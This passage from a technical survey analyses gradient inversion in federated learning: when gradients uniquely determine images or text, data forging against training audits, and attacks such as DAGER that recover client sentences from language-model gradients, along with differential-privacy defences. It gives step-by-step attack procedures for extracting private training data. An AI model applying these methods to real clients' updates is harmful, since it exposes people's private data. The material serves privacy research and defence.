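| 16 | 16 | 0.206 | 0.077 | 0.161 |
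| 16 | 32 | 0.155 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.350 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.288 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.482 | 0.358 | 0.206 |
| 64 | 96 | 0.452 | 0.281 | 0.200 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.565 | 0.504 | 0.474 |
| 128 | 160 | 0.555 | 0.496 | 0.483 |

When the number of dummy images matches the batch size, the subspace methods sometimes reconstruct one image twice and miss another. Adding extra dummy images gives the search more chances to find the missing one. The observed gradient is the same either way, so the images missed at the correct size were still recoverable.

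The soft affine variant gained most where the assumed batch size was exactly double the true one. Doubling allows an exact solution, because a batch that contains every image twice has the same average gradient as the original. A batch of 96 cannot repeat 64 different images equally often. Smaller batches are easier to reconstruct anyway, so it is unclear from the table whether exact doubling matters.

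When the batch size is overestimated, the scores count only the best reconstructions, as many as there are true images. An attacker would have to discard the extra reconstructions without seeing the originals. Bouros and Liavas consider this easy for images, but it would be harder for data that people cannot judge by eye.

### Missing information or a failed search

*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) describes gradient inversion as "often under-determined" and proposes using a prior to address this. Wang and colleagues object that researchers concluded from failed attacks that gradients contain too little information, when the attacks may have failed only because the optimisation problem is difficult.

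They support this by deriving the NP-completeness of the search problem from a 2019 theorem by Lei and colleagues. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly by computing its gradient, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Uniqueness does not remove the difficulty. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, remains essentially as hard when the solver knows there is at most one solution.

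However, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. A single input to a fully connected network with biases is normally easy to recover, so the hard cases must be others, such as networks whose later layers block every derivative. The result is a reason not to expect one search to work on every network, but it cannot explain why a particular search failed on a particular ResNet.

*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* gives weak evidence that gradients lack the information needed to determine the training images. It cites the twin images of Zhu and Blaschko, but its main experiments use ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes practically rule out such twins. There is also no obvious shortage of equations, since four images of 64 by 64 pixels have 49,152 unknown values and a standard ResNet-18 has over 11 million parameters. The network's first layer turns the 12,288 values of each image into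 65,536 outputs, so even if ReLU removes half of them, enough remain to determine the image. The paper's guarantee for its method, Property 1, assumes that the true image is the only minimum of the matching error. The proof also requires activation functions with continuous slopes, which excludes the ReLU of a standard ResNet-18.

Even the best possible search could not recover an image from the gradient alone if the first layer gives too few equations to determine it, or a whole batch if the batch has more images than a narrow first layer has neurons.

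An attacker can partly distinguish the two kinds of failure by looking at the final matching error. If the error is well above zero, as in the test by Fan and colleagues, the search has not found a solution. If it is almost zero and the image is still wrong, either the solution is not unique or the problem is unstable. This happened in the vision transformer experiment of Lu and colleagues, where meaningless patterns had almost the same gradient as the true digit. Papers that report only image quality don't show which kind of failure occurred.

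### What a prior adds

The total variation penalty is a mild prior that favours smooth images. A generative model is a much stronger prior. It is a network trained to produce realistic images from short lists of numbers called latent codes. The attack in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* first searches for the latent code whose image best matches the gradient, then adjusts the generator's weights to improve the match. The table gives the average PSNR for batches of four ImageNet images on an untrained ResNet-18.

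| What the search adjusts | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 13.8 |
| Latent codes of a trained generator | 14.3 |
| Weights of an untrained generator | 14.7 |
| Latent codes, then weights, of a trained generator | 15.6 |
| Pixels, with batch normalisation statistics | 15.5 |
| Latent codes, then weights, with these statistics | 16.3 |

With the generator, batches of 32 were reconstructed about as well as batches of four without it. But part of the gain does not come from knowledge of the data. Adjusting the weights of an untrained generator, which has seen no images, still beat adjusting pixels by 0.9 in PSNR, although LPIPS got worse. The generator's structure may favour natural-looking images, or searching over its weights may be easier than searching over pixels. A prior can therefore improve results even if the gradient already determines the data.

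A strong prior can also make reconstructed images look convincing when the gradient provides no information about the originals. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* reports a test of GGL, an attack that searches only the latent codes of a generator trained on ImageNet. When random noise replaced the client's gradient, GGL still produced convincing images of the right kind of object, because it had the labels and the generator supplied realistic detail. With the real gradients of CIFAR-100 images, which differ from the generator's training data, the results did not resemble the originals even in content.

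Even an accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the gradient map is injective. At best, it suggests that no other image the generator can produce matches the gradient equally well, and many images the generator cannot produce may also match. The three-number convolutional example shows how a prior can hide this ambiguity. Every input of the form (0.2 + 4t, 0.5 − 2t, 0.9 + t) has the same gradient as the true input, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), as long as both filter outputs stay the same. A prior that picks the smoothest of these, with the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbours, returns about (0.25, 0.47, 0.91). This reconstruction has zero matching error and a PSNR of 29, higher than any score in FedLeak's tests, even though infinitely many inputs have the same gradient.

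## Whether valid images and text restore uniqueness

Many of the substitute batches in the previous sections are not valid data, because their pixels take arbitrary real values and some of their labels are arbitrary lists of numbers. A stored image has whole-number pixels from 0 to 255, a class label is one-hot, and a text is a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) from a model's fixed vocabulary. The number of valid batches of a given size is therefore finite. Even if infinitely many real-valued batches share a gradient, each valid batch may still have a gradient that no other valid batch has.

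### Whole-number pixels

A single weighted sum of two pixels, p and q, can determine both when they are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as p + 256q does. The sum p + √2·q also works, because if two different pairs gave the same sum, √2 would be a ratio of whole numbers, which it is not. Rounding can remove this uniqueness. For example, if a computer rounds √2 to 1.41, the pairs (141, 0) and (0, 100) both give 141.

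The same holds for the substitute batches in networks with a narrow first layer. These substitutes keep every first-layer output fixed, so each change δ to an image must satisfy w_j · δ = 0 for every neuron j. If the original and substitute images are both valid, δ is a list of whole numbers. When the weights come from a continuous random distribution, with probability 1 no nonzero list of whole numbers satisfies any of these equations.

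Other substitutes change the first-layer outputs, but a more general argument excludes them too in some networks. It adapts a proof from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a transformer language model with random initial weights almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states, the vectors that the network computes internally. The theorem does not concern gradients, but the method of proof also applies to them.

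For any two different valid batches of the same size, the squared distance between their gradients is a function of the weights. With a smooth activation such as tanh, this function is analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, which random weights avoid with probability 1. Since there are finitely many pairs of valid batches, random weights avoid all of these sets at once with probability 1. At such weights, two batches have the same gradient only if their gradients match at every setting of the weights.

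It remains to find, for each pair, some weights at which the gradients differ. Take a classifier with one hidden layer, biases and softmax outputs, and set its output weights to zero. Every image then gets the same probability p_c for class c, and the derivative for the weight from a hidden neuron to class c is

(1/b) · Σ_i (p_c − y_ic)·σ(w·x_i + β)

where w and β are the neuron's weights and bias, and y_ic is 1 if image i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Unless σ is a polynomial, the terms σ(w·x + β) for different images are linearly independent as functions of w and β. The derivatives of two batches can therefore agree for all w, β and p_c only if the batches contain the same images with the same labels. In such a network, the exact gradient almost surely determines every valid batch of known size, up to order, even if the hidden layer has a single neuron.

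ReLU is not analytic, and valid images can share a gradient in a ReLU network. With 200 first-layer ReLU neurons, random weights and zero biases, a 1962 theorem by J. G. Wendel implies that there is almost always a region of nonnegative 784-pixel inputs that turn every neuron off. Valid images in this region look like noise, and all those with the same label have the same gradient. Valid images can also share a gradient because of the architecture. In a circularly padded convolutional network that averages over positions, an image and its shifted copies, which are also valid images, have the same gradient at every setting of the weights.

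### Rounded gradients

Rounding can make batches with slightly different gradients indistinguishable, and counting bits shows when this must happen. With the labels fixed, the gradient of a fully connected network depends on the images only through the first layer's outputs and weight derivatives. For b images of 784 pixels and d₁ first-layer neurons, these total d₁·(b + 784) numbers. The table compares the information in the images with that in these numbers, at 30 bits per number.

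| First-layer neurons | Images | Bits in the images | Numbers that fix the gradient | Bits in these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 100,352 | 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 8 | 32 | 200,704 | 6,528 | 195,840 |

In both cases, infinitely many real-valued batches share each gradient. With ten neurons and 16 images, valid batches are so sparse that their gradients are extremely unlikely to match to 30 bits. With eight neurons and 32 images, there are 2⁴⁸⁶⁴ times as many valid batches as distinguishable gradient values, so almost every valid batch has a gradient that matches another's to 30 bits.

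Nearly all valid batches are noise, however, so the count does not prove that a batch of real digits has a match. Any match would probably look like static. An attacker who accepts only recognisable pictures has far fewer candidates, but then relies on a prior.

### Data forging

Valid substitutes also matter for auditing what data a model was trained on. A model's owner can log the batch and resulting weights at each training step, and an auditor can check the log by repeating the steps. Data forging falsifies this log by swapping in a batch with nearly the same gradient. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced data forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* and concluded that comparing weights cannot prove that a model has forgotten an example.

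They support this with a limit theorem. If two datasets come from the same source, the probability that a batch from one has the same gradient as a batch from the other, to within any fixed error ε, approaches 1 as the batch size b grows. This happens because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples, and averages over large batches vary little. Let V be the sum of the variances of the gradient's entries for one random example. The squared distance between the gradients of two independent batches is 2V/b on average. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, the distance exceeds ε with probability at most 2V/(bε²).

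The theorem shows that gradients become hard to tell apart, but not that they become identical. It can also require enormous batches. If V is 1, the typical distance falls to 10⁻⁷ only at about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images. Thudi and colleagues' practical attack therefore draws many random batches from the permitted data and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to the target.

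Thudi and colleagues treat arbitrarily similar weights as identical because computers store them with finite precision. Near 0.1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so with a learning rate of 0.01, two gradient entries must differ by less than about one millionth to reliably produce the same stored weight.

Teodora Baluta and her co-authors replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They give conditions that prove a training step unforgeable, which an auditor can check using a model's saved weights. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group also proved that existing forging methods cannot reach exact equality, and argued that auditors should accept no error because a computer's arithmetic is deterministic.

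If the gradients of all the examples in a dataset are linearly independent, no two different batches drawn from it have the same average gradient, because subtracting one average from the other would give a nontrivial combination of those gradients equal to zero. This proves uniqueness only among batches drawn from that dataset, and linear independence requires the model to have at least as many parameters as the dataset has examples.

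### Forging error against hardware error

Suliman and colleagues consider a zero-error rule unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware. Floating-point addition gives slightly different results in different orders, and the order on a graphics processor depends on speed tests run beforehand. With this tuning switched off, repeating a step on the same processor gave exactly the same weights, but on a different model of processor the weights differed by about 10⁻⁶.

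They therefore measured ordinary hardware error by repeating each training log ten times and recording the largest distance between the original and repeated weights. In 32-bit training, the largest error was about 10⁻⁶, for a transformer. Errors were larger in two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, the second of which keeps fewer digits.

| Network | Data | Parameters | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
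|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Adult (census records) | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer | IMDB (film reviews) | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not given |
| VGGmini (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Existing forging attacks did much worse. When they replaced a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest hardware error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single example was easier, but the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the hardware error, depending on the example and the stage of training. It was smallest when the model already had a low loss on the example, because such an example contributes little to the gradient. In bfloat16 training with batches of 100, some single replacements came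 within the range of hardware error, so an auditor could miss them.

All of these attacks choose replacements from real data, so they produce valid batches whose gradients are not close enough. Suliman and colleagues construct substitute batches from linear equations. The gradients of these batches are close enough, but their pixels are not whole numbers. Rounding the pixels does not solve the problem, because it changes the neurons' outputs. If a first-layer neuron's weights form a vector of length 1, rounding 784 pixels to the nearest 1/255 typically shifts its output by about 0.001.

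### The infeasibility conjecture

Suliman and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that finding another valid batch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression. The task resembles integer programming, the problem of finding whole numbers within fixed bounds that satisfy linear equations. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but that is a worst-case result, so it supports the conjecture only weakly.

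They also searched exhaustively in tiny cases, with four-pixel images, three classes, and batches of up to five images. Each pixel had between two and six possible values. The models were logistic regression and a network with ten hidden ReLU neurons. They found no substitute for the chosen batch in any search they completed, the largest of which covered 7,556,328 batches.

For logistic regression with three or more images, requiring valid images does restore uniqueness in the searches. Three images have 12 unknown pixel values, but the gradient has at most ten independent entries, so other real-valued images can produce the same gradient. However, exact matches between valid batches are unlikely anyway with random weights, and the searches could not be run at close to realistic sizes. Even two-pixel images with 256 possible values per pixel would give 1.9 × 10¹⁰ batches of two.

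Some valid batches do have valid substitutes that are easy to find. Consider logistic regression on images of two pixels, with two classes, cat and dog:

| Image | Label in batch A | Label in batch B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 255) | cat | dog |
| (255, 0) | cat | dog |
| (0, 0) | dog | cat |
| (255, 255) | dog | cat |

Both batches contain the same images, so the model's predictions are the same. The labels affect the gradient only through the number and sum of the images in each class. In both batches, each class has two images that sum to (255, 255), so the gradients are identical for all weights.

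This example shows that valid pixels and one-hot labels are not enough for uniqueness in logistic regression. It does not refute the conjecture, which concerns finding a substitute for a given batch, and real photographs almost never add up this exactly. Since only the labels change, an owner also could not use the example to deny having trained on an image. A hidden layer with a smooth activation removes the coincidence, by the argument from analytic functions.

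If the auditor tolerates hardware error, valid substitutes probably exist for many large batches in narrow networks, as the bit count for 32 images suggests. A forger's obstacle would then be finding them.

### Testing every word in the vocabulary

Text gives an attacker a much smaller set to search. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an attacker can test each of them in turn. *DAGER* uses the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer for this test. Let z_i be the vector of d numbers that represents token i, and g_i the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's query. The gradient is then

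∂ℓ/∂Q = Σ_i z_i·g_iᵀ

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the batch. As with the first-layer gradient of a batch of images, this matrix reveals the span of the inputs, here the token vectors, if the batch has fewer than d tokens and the vectors g_i are linearly independent. For images, knowing the span leaves the attacker to find where in it the inputs lie. For text, the attacker only has to check which vocabulary entries lie in it.

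The attack has two stages:

1. **Find the tokens.** For each vocabulary entry at each position, the attacker measures the distance from its vector to the span and keeps it if the distance is below 10⁻⁵.
2. **Build the sentences.** In GPT-2 and similar models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker extends each partial sentence by one candidate token at a time, runs it through the first block of the network, and keeps it if the resulting vector lies within 10⁻³ of the span of the second layer's gradient.

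The test relies on a theorem that a random vector almost surely lies outside the span. Token vectors are not random, and the first stage lets false candidates through. For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, it left nearly 300 candidates for the first token. A likely cause is that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector. If one token occurs at positions 1 and 5, the span contains roughly the difference between the two position vectors, so any other token at position 5 also passes the test at position 1. The second stage removed all candidates except the 32 true first tokens.

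The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues rules out two partial sentences having the same hidden state, in which case the second stage could not tell them apart. It does not guarantee that the second stage rejects every wrong sentence, because a wrong sentence's state could differ from every true one and still lie in their span. Different states could also be too close for the attack to distinguish. Among 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found a minimum distance of about 0.001 between first-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the attack's tolerance.

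### Where the span test fails

The test fails once the number of tokens in the batch reaches about d, the length of the token vectors. The gradient's columns then span the whole space, so every vocabulary entry passes. This is the same threshold as for images, with tokens in place of images and d in place of the first layer's width. The table gives ROUGE-1, roughly the percentage of words recovered, for three collections of sentences.

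| Model | Vector length d | Sentences | b = 32 | b = 64 | b = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | CoLA, 4 to 9 words | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | SST-2, 4 to 13 words | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | Rotten Tomatoes, 10 to 27 words | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | CoLA | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | SST-2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

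The larger model therefore leaked more, though the attack took about five hours per batch of 128 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. On GPT-2, the attack also recovered a single 512-token text perfectly.

The attack fails differently on BERT, in which every hidden state depends on the whole sentence. The attacker therefore cannot build sentences word by word and must try combinations of words, whose number grows exponentially with sentence length. *DAGER* limits the search to ten million sequences. It recovered single sentences perfectly, but its ROUGE-1 for batches of eight fell to between 37 and 74. The drop comes from the search, since the batches were too small to fill the token space.

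If clients train low-rank matrices, the rank r replaces d. At a rank of 256, the attack still scored about 95. *MineGrad* (2026) reports that its results get much worse when the rank is below the text length, which was 16 tokens in that test. *MineGrad* also presents an attack that recovers nearly all tokens at rank 4, but it requires modules that the attacker designs, so a passive server cannot use it.

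### More tokens than dimensions

*DAGER* describes exact reconstruction as unachievable when the batch has more tokens than d. This limit holds for its span test, but the whole gradient contains far more information than this test uses. GPT-2 has 137 million parameters, so its gradient takes up about 4.4 billion bits at 32 bits per parameter. A token carries at most 15.6 bits, so counting bits alone would not rule out uniqueness for batches of fewer than about 280 million tokens.

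Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recover sentences beyond this limit. Their attacker sees only the average gradient of several clients, which for the question of uniqueness is the gradient of one large batch. The attack requires no changes to the model. It works best on models with parallel residual connections, such as Pythia and GPT-J, and repeats four steps:

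1. **List the tokens.** If a model uses separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, as Pythia does, the gradient row for a token in the input matrix is nonzero only if the token occurs in the input. This holds for any number of tokens.
2. **Propose sentences.** The attacker builds candidate sentences from the listed tokens, guided by the gradient of the output matrix and by how fluent the model finds each sentence.
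3. **Verify them.** The attacker computes each candidate's own gradient and compares it with the observed one, token by token. If the sentence was in the batch, several of its tokens should match with the same scaling factor.
4. **Subtract them.** The attacker removes the verified sentences' contributions from the gradient and starts again.

A token that occurs in only one sentence of the batch isolates that sentence's contribution to the gradient, as a ReLU neuron activated by only one example isolates that example's. Subtracting the contributions of some sentences can leave more tokens that occur in only one of the remaining sentences.

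In one test on Pythia-160M, where d is 768, the batch held 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens each, or about 2,000 tokens in total. The first pass recovered 51 sentences and seven more passes recovered another 49, all of them correct. The attack recovered only 48 sentences without the fluency score and none without the output matrix's gradient. The fluency score is a prior, but the attacker uses it only to propose sentences and uses the gradient to decide which ones to accept.

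The recovery rate fell as batches grew, to between 41 and 43 per cent for 512 sentences of up to eight tokens, and approached zero for much larger batches. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100 per cent precision, meaning that every accepted sentence was in the batch, but in their test on longer emails precision was 80 per cent for texts of up to 64 tokens and 67 per cent for texts of up to 96. A sentence that passes verification may therefore not be in the batch.

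They also report that the attacks in *DAGER* and *SOMP* (2026) recovered no complete sentence in any of their tests, even below the limit of d tokens. *SOMP* looks for a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one and, by its own description, has no worst-case guarantees. The result for *DAGER* may be partly due to the scoring. When a model learns to predict the next token, the last token of each text is a target but never an input, so the span test cannot find it, and an attack that recovers every other token would still score zero on complete sentences.

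## Noisy, partial and pooled updates

In practice a server rarely holds the exact gradient of one known batch. Clients may add noise, take several training steps before they report, combine their updates with those of other clients, or train only a small part of the model. These practices affect uniqueness, search and stability in different ways.

### Noise and the Jacobian

Noise changes how far the best-fitting batch is from the true one, but not how many batches fit the exact gradient. For small errors, this distance depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each gradient entry (rows) with respect to each data value (columns). A small change Δ in the data changes the gradient by about JΔ. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes in certain perpendicular directions. If a singular value is 0.001, changing the data by 0.1 in the corresponding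 direction changes the gradient by 0.0001.

A linear model with weights (1, 0) and loss ½(w·x − y)² has the gradient (w·x − y)x. The table compares two inputs that differ by 0.1 in the second pixel.

| Label | Gradient of (0.6, 0.8) | Gradient of (0.6, 0.7) | Distance | Smallest singular value of J at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.42) | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 0.59 | (0.006, 0.008) | (0.006, 0.007) | 0.001 | 0.006 |

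When the model predicts the label almost perfectly, an error of 0.001 in the gradient hides a change of 0.1 in the pixel.

If every singular value is above zero, no other nearby input has the same gradient, but distant inputs, such as the rescaled twins of two-class networks, can still share it. A singular value of zero does not prove that the solution is ambiguous. For example, the cubing function has slope zero at zero and is still injective.

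Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, use the Jacobian to predict how well noise protects an image. If the client adds a small noise vector δ to the gradient and the attacker finds the best match, the error in the image is about

‖(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀδ‖

The inversion influence function estimates how much noise in the gradient changes the reconstructed input. If the noise in each gradient entry is independent with standard deviation s, the expected squared error is s² times the sum of 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian of the gradient with respect to the input. A single singular value of 0.01 therefore contributes as much as 10,000 singular values of 1. Most of the noise has no effect on the reconstruction, because in a network with 11 million parameters and an input of 3,072 pixel values, only the part of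 the noise in a 3,072-dimensional subspace changes the solution.

The derivation assumes that exactly one input fits each gradient, so it cannot be evidence of uniqueness. It also requires JᵀJ to be invertible. For networks where JᵀJ is nearly singular, Zhang and colleagues add a constant to it and tune the constant until the formula fits the measured errors, so some of the agreement comes from the tuning. They also give a lower bound that needs only the largest singular value.

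The prediction was tested on LeNet, a small convolutional network, where the squared singular values ranged from about 0.01 to more than 1. For each image, noise of the same size was added in four different directions. On MNIST, the squared error of gradient matching was close to the predicted 1/σ². On CIFAR-10 it followed the prediction less closely, though 1/σ² was still a lower bound. The lower bound also tracked reconstruction quality for ResNet-152 on ImageNet and for text in BERT and GPT-2.

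Ordinary random noise therefore protects some examples much better than others. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of variance 0.001 to the gradients of a trained MNIST model, the errors varied widely between images and between digit classes, so some images were poorly protected even though the average looked reassuring. Protection also depended on the initial weights. It was weakest with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, similar to those in the first gradient-matching experiments, and strongest with the Kaiming and Xavier schemes, which scale the weights to the size of the layer.

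Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) seem to find the opposite in *SoK*, a survey with new experiments that appeared at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium. They score a model by the inverse of the Jacobian's average size near an image. They attacked nine image classifiers during 100 rounds of training and got good reconstructions while the score was high, meaning the gradient changed slowly with the image. For VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a small Jacobian should make recovery worse. But the formula describes how noise affects a perfect attacker, whereas Du and colleagues intend their score to show the smoothness of the function a real attacker has to search. The average size of a Jacobian also depends mostly on its largest singular values, while stability depends on the smallest.

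### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whatever the network. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small additional probability. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C, sums the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, where σ is called the noise multiplier. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) also describes a local version, in which each client adds the noise before sending its update, so the server never receives an exact update.

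The protection holds even when different images have very different gradients. Suppose the attacker knows every example in the batch except one, which is either image A or image B. After clipping, the gradients of A and B are at most 2C apart. The best possible test picks the image whose batch sum would be closer to the noisy sum, and it is right with probability at most Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This limit is 84 per cent for σ = 1, 60 per cent for σ = 4 and 54 per cent for σ = 10, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the client uses the same image in n rounds with fresh noise each time, the limit rises to Φ(√n/σ), which is 84 per cent for 16 rounds at σ = 4.

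*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) tests bounds of this kind on a model whose loss is a weighted sum of the inputs. Without clipping and noise, each example's gradient is the input itself. The clipping threshold C is 0.3, which is small enough to clip every gradient. Clipping removes the input's length but keeps its direction, which only the noise and the random choice of examples at each step hide. The attacker weights a list of candidate images by how well each explains the noisy gradients, then averages them. The bound depends on the entropy of the data source, which measures the attacker's initial uncertainty.

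*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) finds that two algorithms with the same ε can resist reconstruction to different degrees. It derives limits on reconstruction directly from the algorithm's settings and presents attacks that come close to those limits. *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier limits assumed unrealistically well-informed attackers, and derives limits for attackers who know nothing about the data in advance.

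In recent measurements, a small amount of noise was enough to stop current attacks. Using batches of 32, Bouros and Liavas clipped gradients to length 1 and added increasing amounts of noise, measured by signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels (dB), the noise vector is as long as the clipped gradient, and at −15 dB it is about 5.6 times as long.

| Network | Data | Lowest ratio at which some images were still recognisable | Noise multiplier σ | Ratio if σ were 1 |
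|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | CIFAR-10 | about 0 dB | 0.0046 | about −47 dB |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | about −15 dB | 0.0026 | about −67 dB |

The last column is derived from the other figures. A noise multiplier near 1 is common in training with formal guarantees, and it would add hundreds of times more noise than these attacks can tolerate. At the multipliers in the table, however, the limit Φ(1/σ) is practically 100 per cent, so the noise that stops these attacks gives no useful guarantee against better ones. Attacks on VGG-16 probably tolerate more noise because it spreads over 138 million entries and little of it falls in the directions that matter to the attacker.

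Better priors may narrow the gap. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) attacks noisy gradients with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, but its bounds on the reconstruction error still grow with the noise. *SOMP* reports that in a preliminary test on GPT-2, the quality of recovered text fell rapidly as noise increased, even for a single text.

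Clipping without noise does very little to prevent reconstruction. For one example, it multiplies the whole gradient by a single number, which cancels in the ratio of weight to bias derivatives and does not affect cosine similarity. Du and colleagues found that clipping had almost no effect on the attacks even when it clearly reduced the model's accuracy. Rounding was more effective. Storing each gradient entry in two bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by at most 5 per cent.

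### Gradients that stand out

Despite its name, the gradient uniqueness measure does not test whether a gradient has only one possible source. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, define it as the degree to which one example's gradient is an outlier among the gradients of the others. For example j with gradient g_j, the measure is

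g_jᵀ S⁺ g_j, where S = Σ g_k·g_kᵀ over all other examples k

S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. It equals the ordinary inverse when S has one. If a model has one parameter and the other examples have gradients 1, 2 and 2, then S = 9. An example with gradient 3 scores 1, and one with gradient 6 scores 4.

Abdelghafar and colleagues show that the score, summed over training, limits how much the final model reveals about whether an example was in the training set. The result covers an attacker who sees only the final weights, whereas a federated server sees every update. It assumes that batch gradients are roughly Gaussian and that each example's gradient is a linear combination of the others. The second assumption excludes linearly independent gradients, for which every batch drawn from the dataset has a different average gradient. When this assumption fails, the score can be badly wrong. If the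 other gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 0), an example with gradient (0, 3) scores zero, even though a nonzero second entry in a batch's average gradient reveals that the batch contains it.

The main experiment removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and ran a membership attack, which guesses whether a given example was in the training set. The result was compared with DP-SGD. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

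| Data | Ordinary training: AUC, accuracy | Top scorers removed: AUC, accuracy | DP-SGD at ε = 8: AUC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73, 80.8% | 0.51, 71.3% (10% removed) | 0.50, 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88, 49.6% | 0.51, 34.9% (20% removed) | 0.50, 9.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.95, 38.7% | 0.52, 25.8% (20% removed) | 0.50, 3.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.74, 82.0% | 0.50, 80.5% (5% removed) | 0.50, 51.2% |

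The comparison probably exaggerates how much noise reduces accuracy. In 2022, Soham De and colleagues reached 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a larger network and careful tuning. Removing examples also gives no privacy guarantee for those that remain.

The score predicted which classes were easiest to reconstruct from a trained model. Across classes, its correlation with the distance between reconstructed and real images was −0.90 on face photographs and −0.96 on MNIST. It seems useful for finding exposed examples, but an attacker cannot use it to determine whether a reconstruction is the only one possible.

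### Several local steps

A FedAvg client reports only after several training steps. If it uses all its data at each of T steps, with learning rate η, the server can calculate

w₀ − w_T = η · [∇L(w₀) + ∇L(w₁) + … + ∇L(w_(T−1))]

where L is the average loss on the client's data. As *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, the server knows w₀ and w_T but not the weights in between, so an attack that treats the update as a single gradient at w₀ fits it less well as T grows. With smaller batches, the client also splits its data in a way the server may not know. The order of the batches matters little when η is small, because it affects the update only through the small shifts in the weights between steps.

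Some analytic attacks still work despite these complications. If a client runs plain gradient descent on one image and the first layer is fully connected with biases, each step adds the image times some number to a first-layer neuron's weights, and adds that same number to its bias. Dividing the neuron's total weight change by its total bias change therefore recovers the image, whatever the learning rate and number of steps, unless the changes cancel out. With several images, each neuron's total weight change is a linear combination of the client's images.

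Different batches of images can also give the same FedAvg update after T local steps. Suppose the first layer has d₁ neurons, and v is a direction perpendicular to its initial weights and to all N of the client's images. Training on these images moves the first layer's weights only along combinations of the images, so the weights stay perpendicular to v, and adding a_i·v to each image i doesn't change the layer's outputs. The update stays the same if, for every neuron and step, the sum over images of a_i times the loss's sensitivity to that neuron's input is zero. This gives at most T·d₁ equations in N unknowns. With 64 MNIST digits, ten first-layer neurons and five full-batch steps, there are 50 equations and 64 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of images give exactly the same update.

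Du and colleagues measured how local steps affect two gradient matching attacks, one that adjusts pixels and one that searches the latent codes of an image generator. The client trained on the same four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images at every step. The table gives LPIPS scores. Du and colleagues consider images with scores above 0.1 unrecognisable.

| Data | Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
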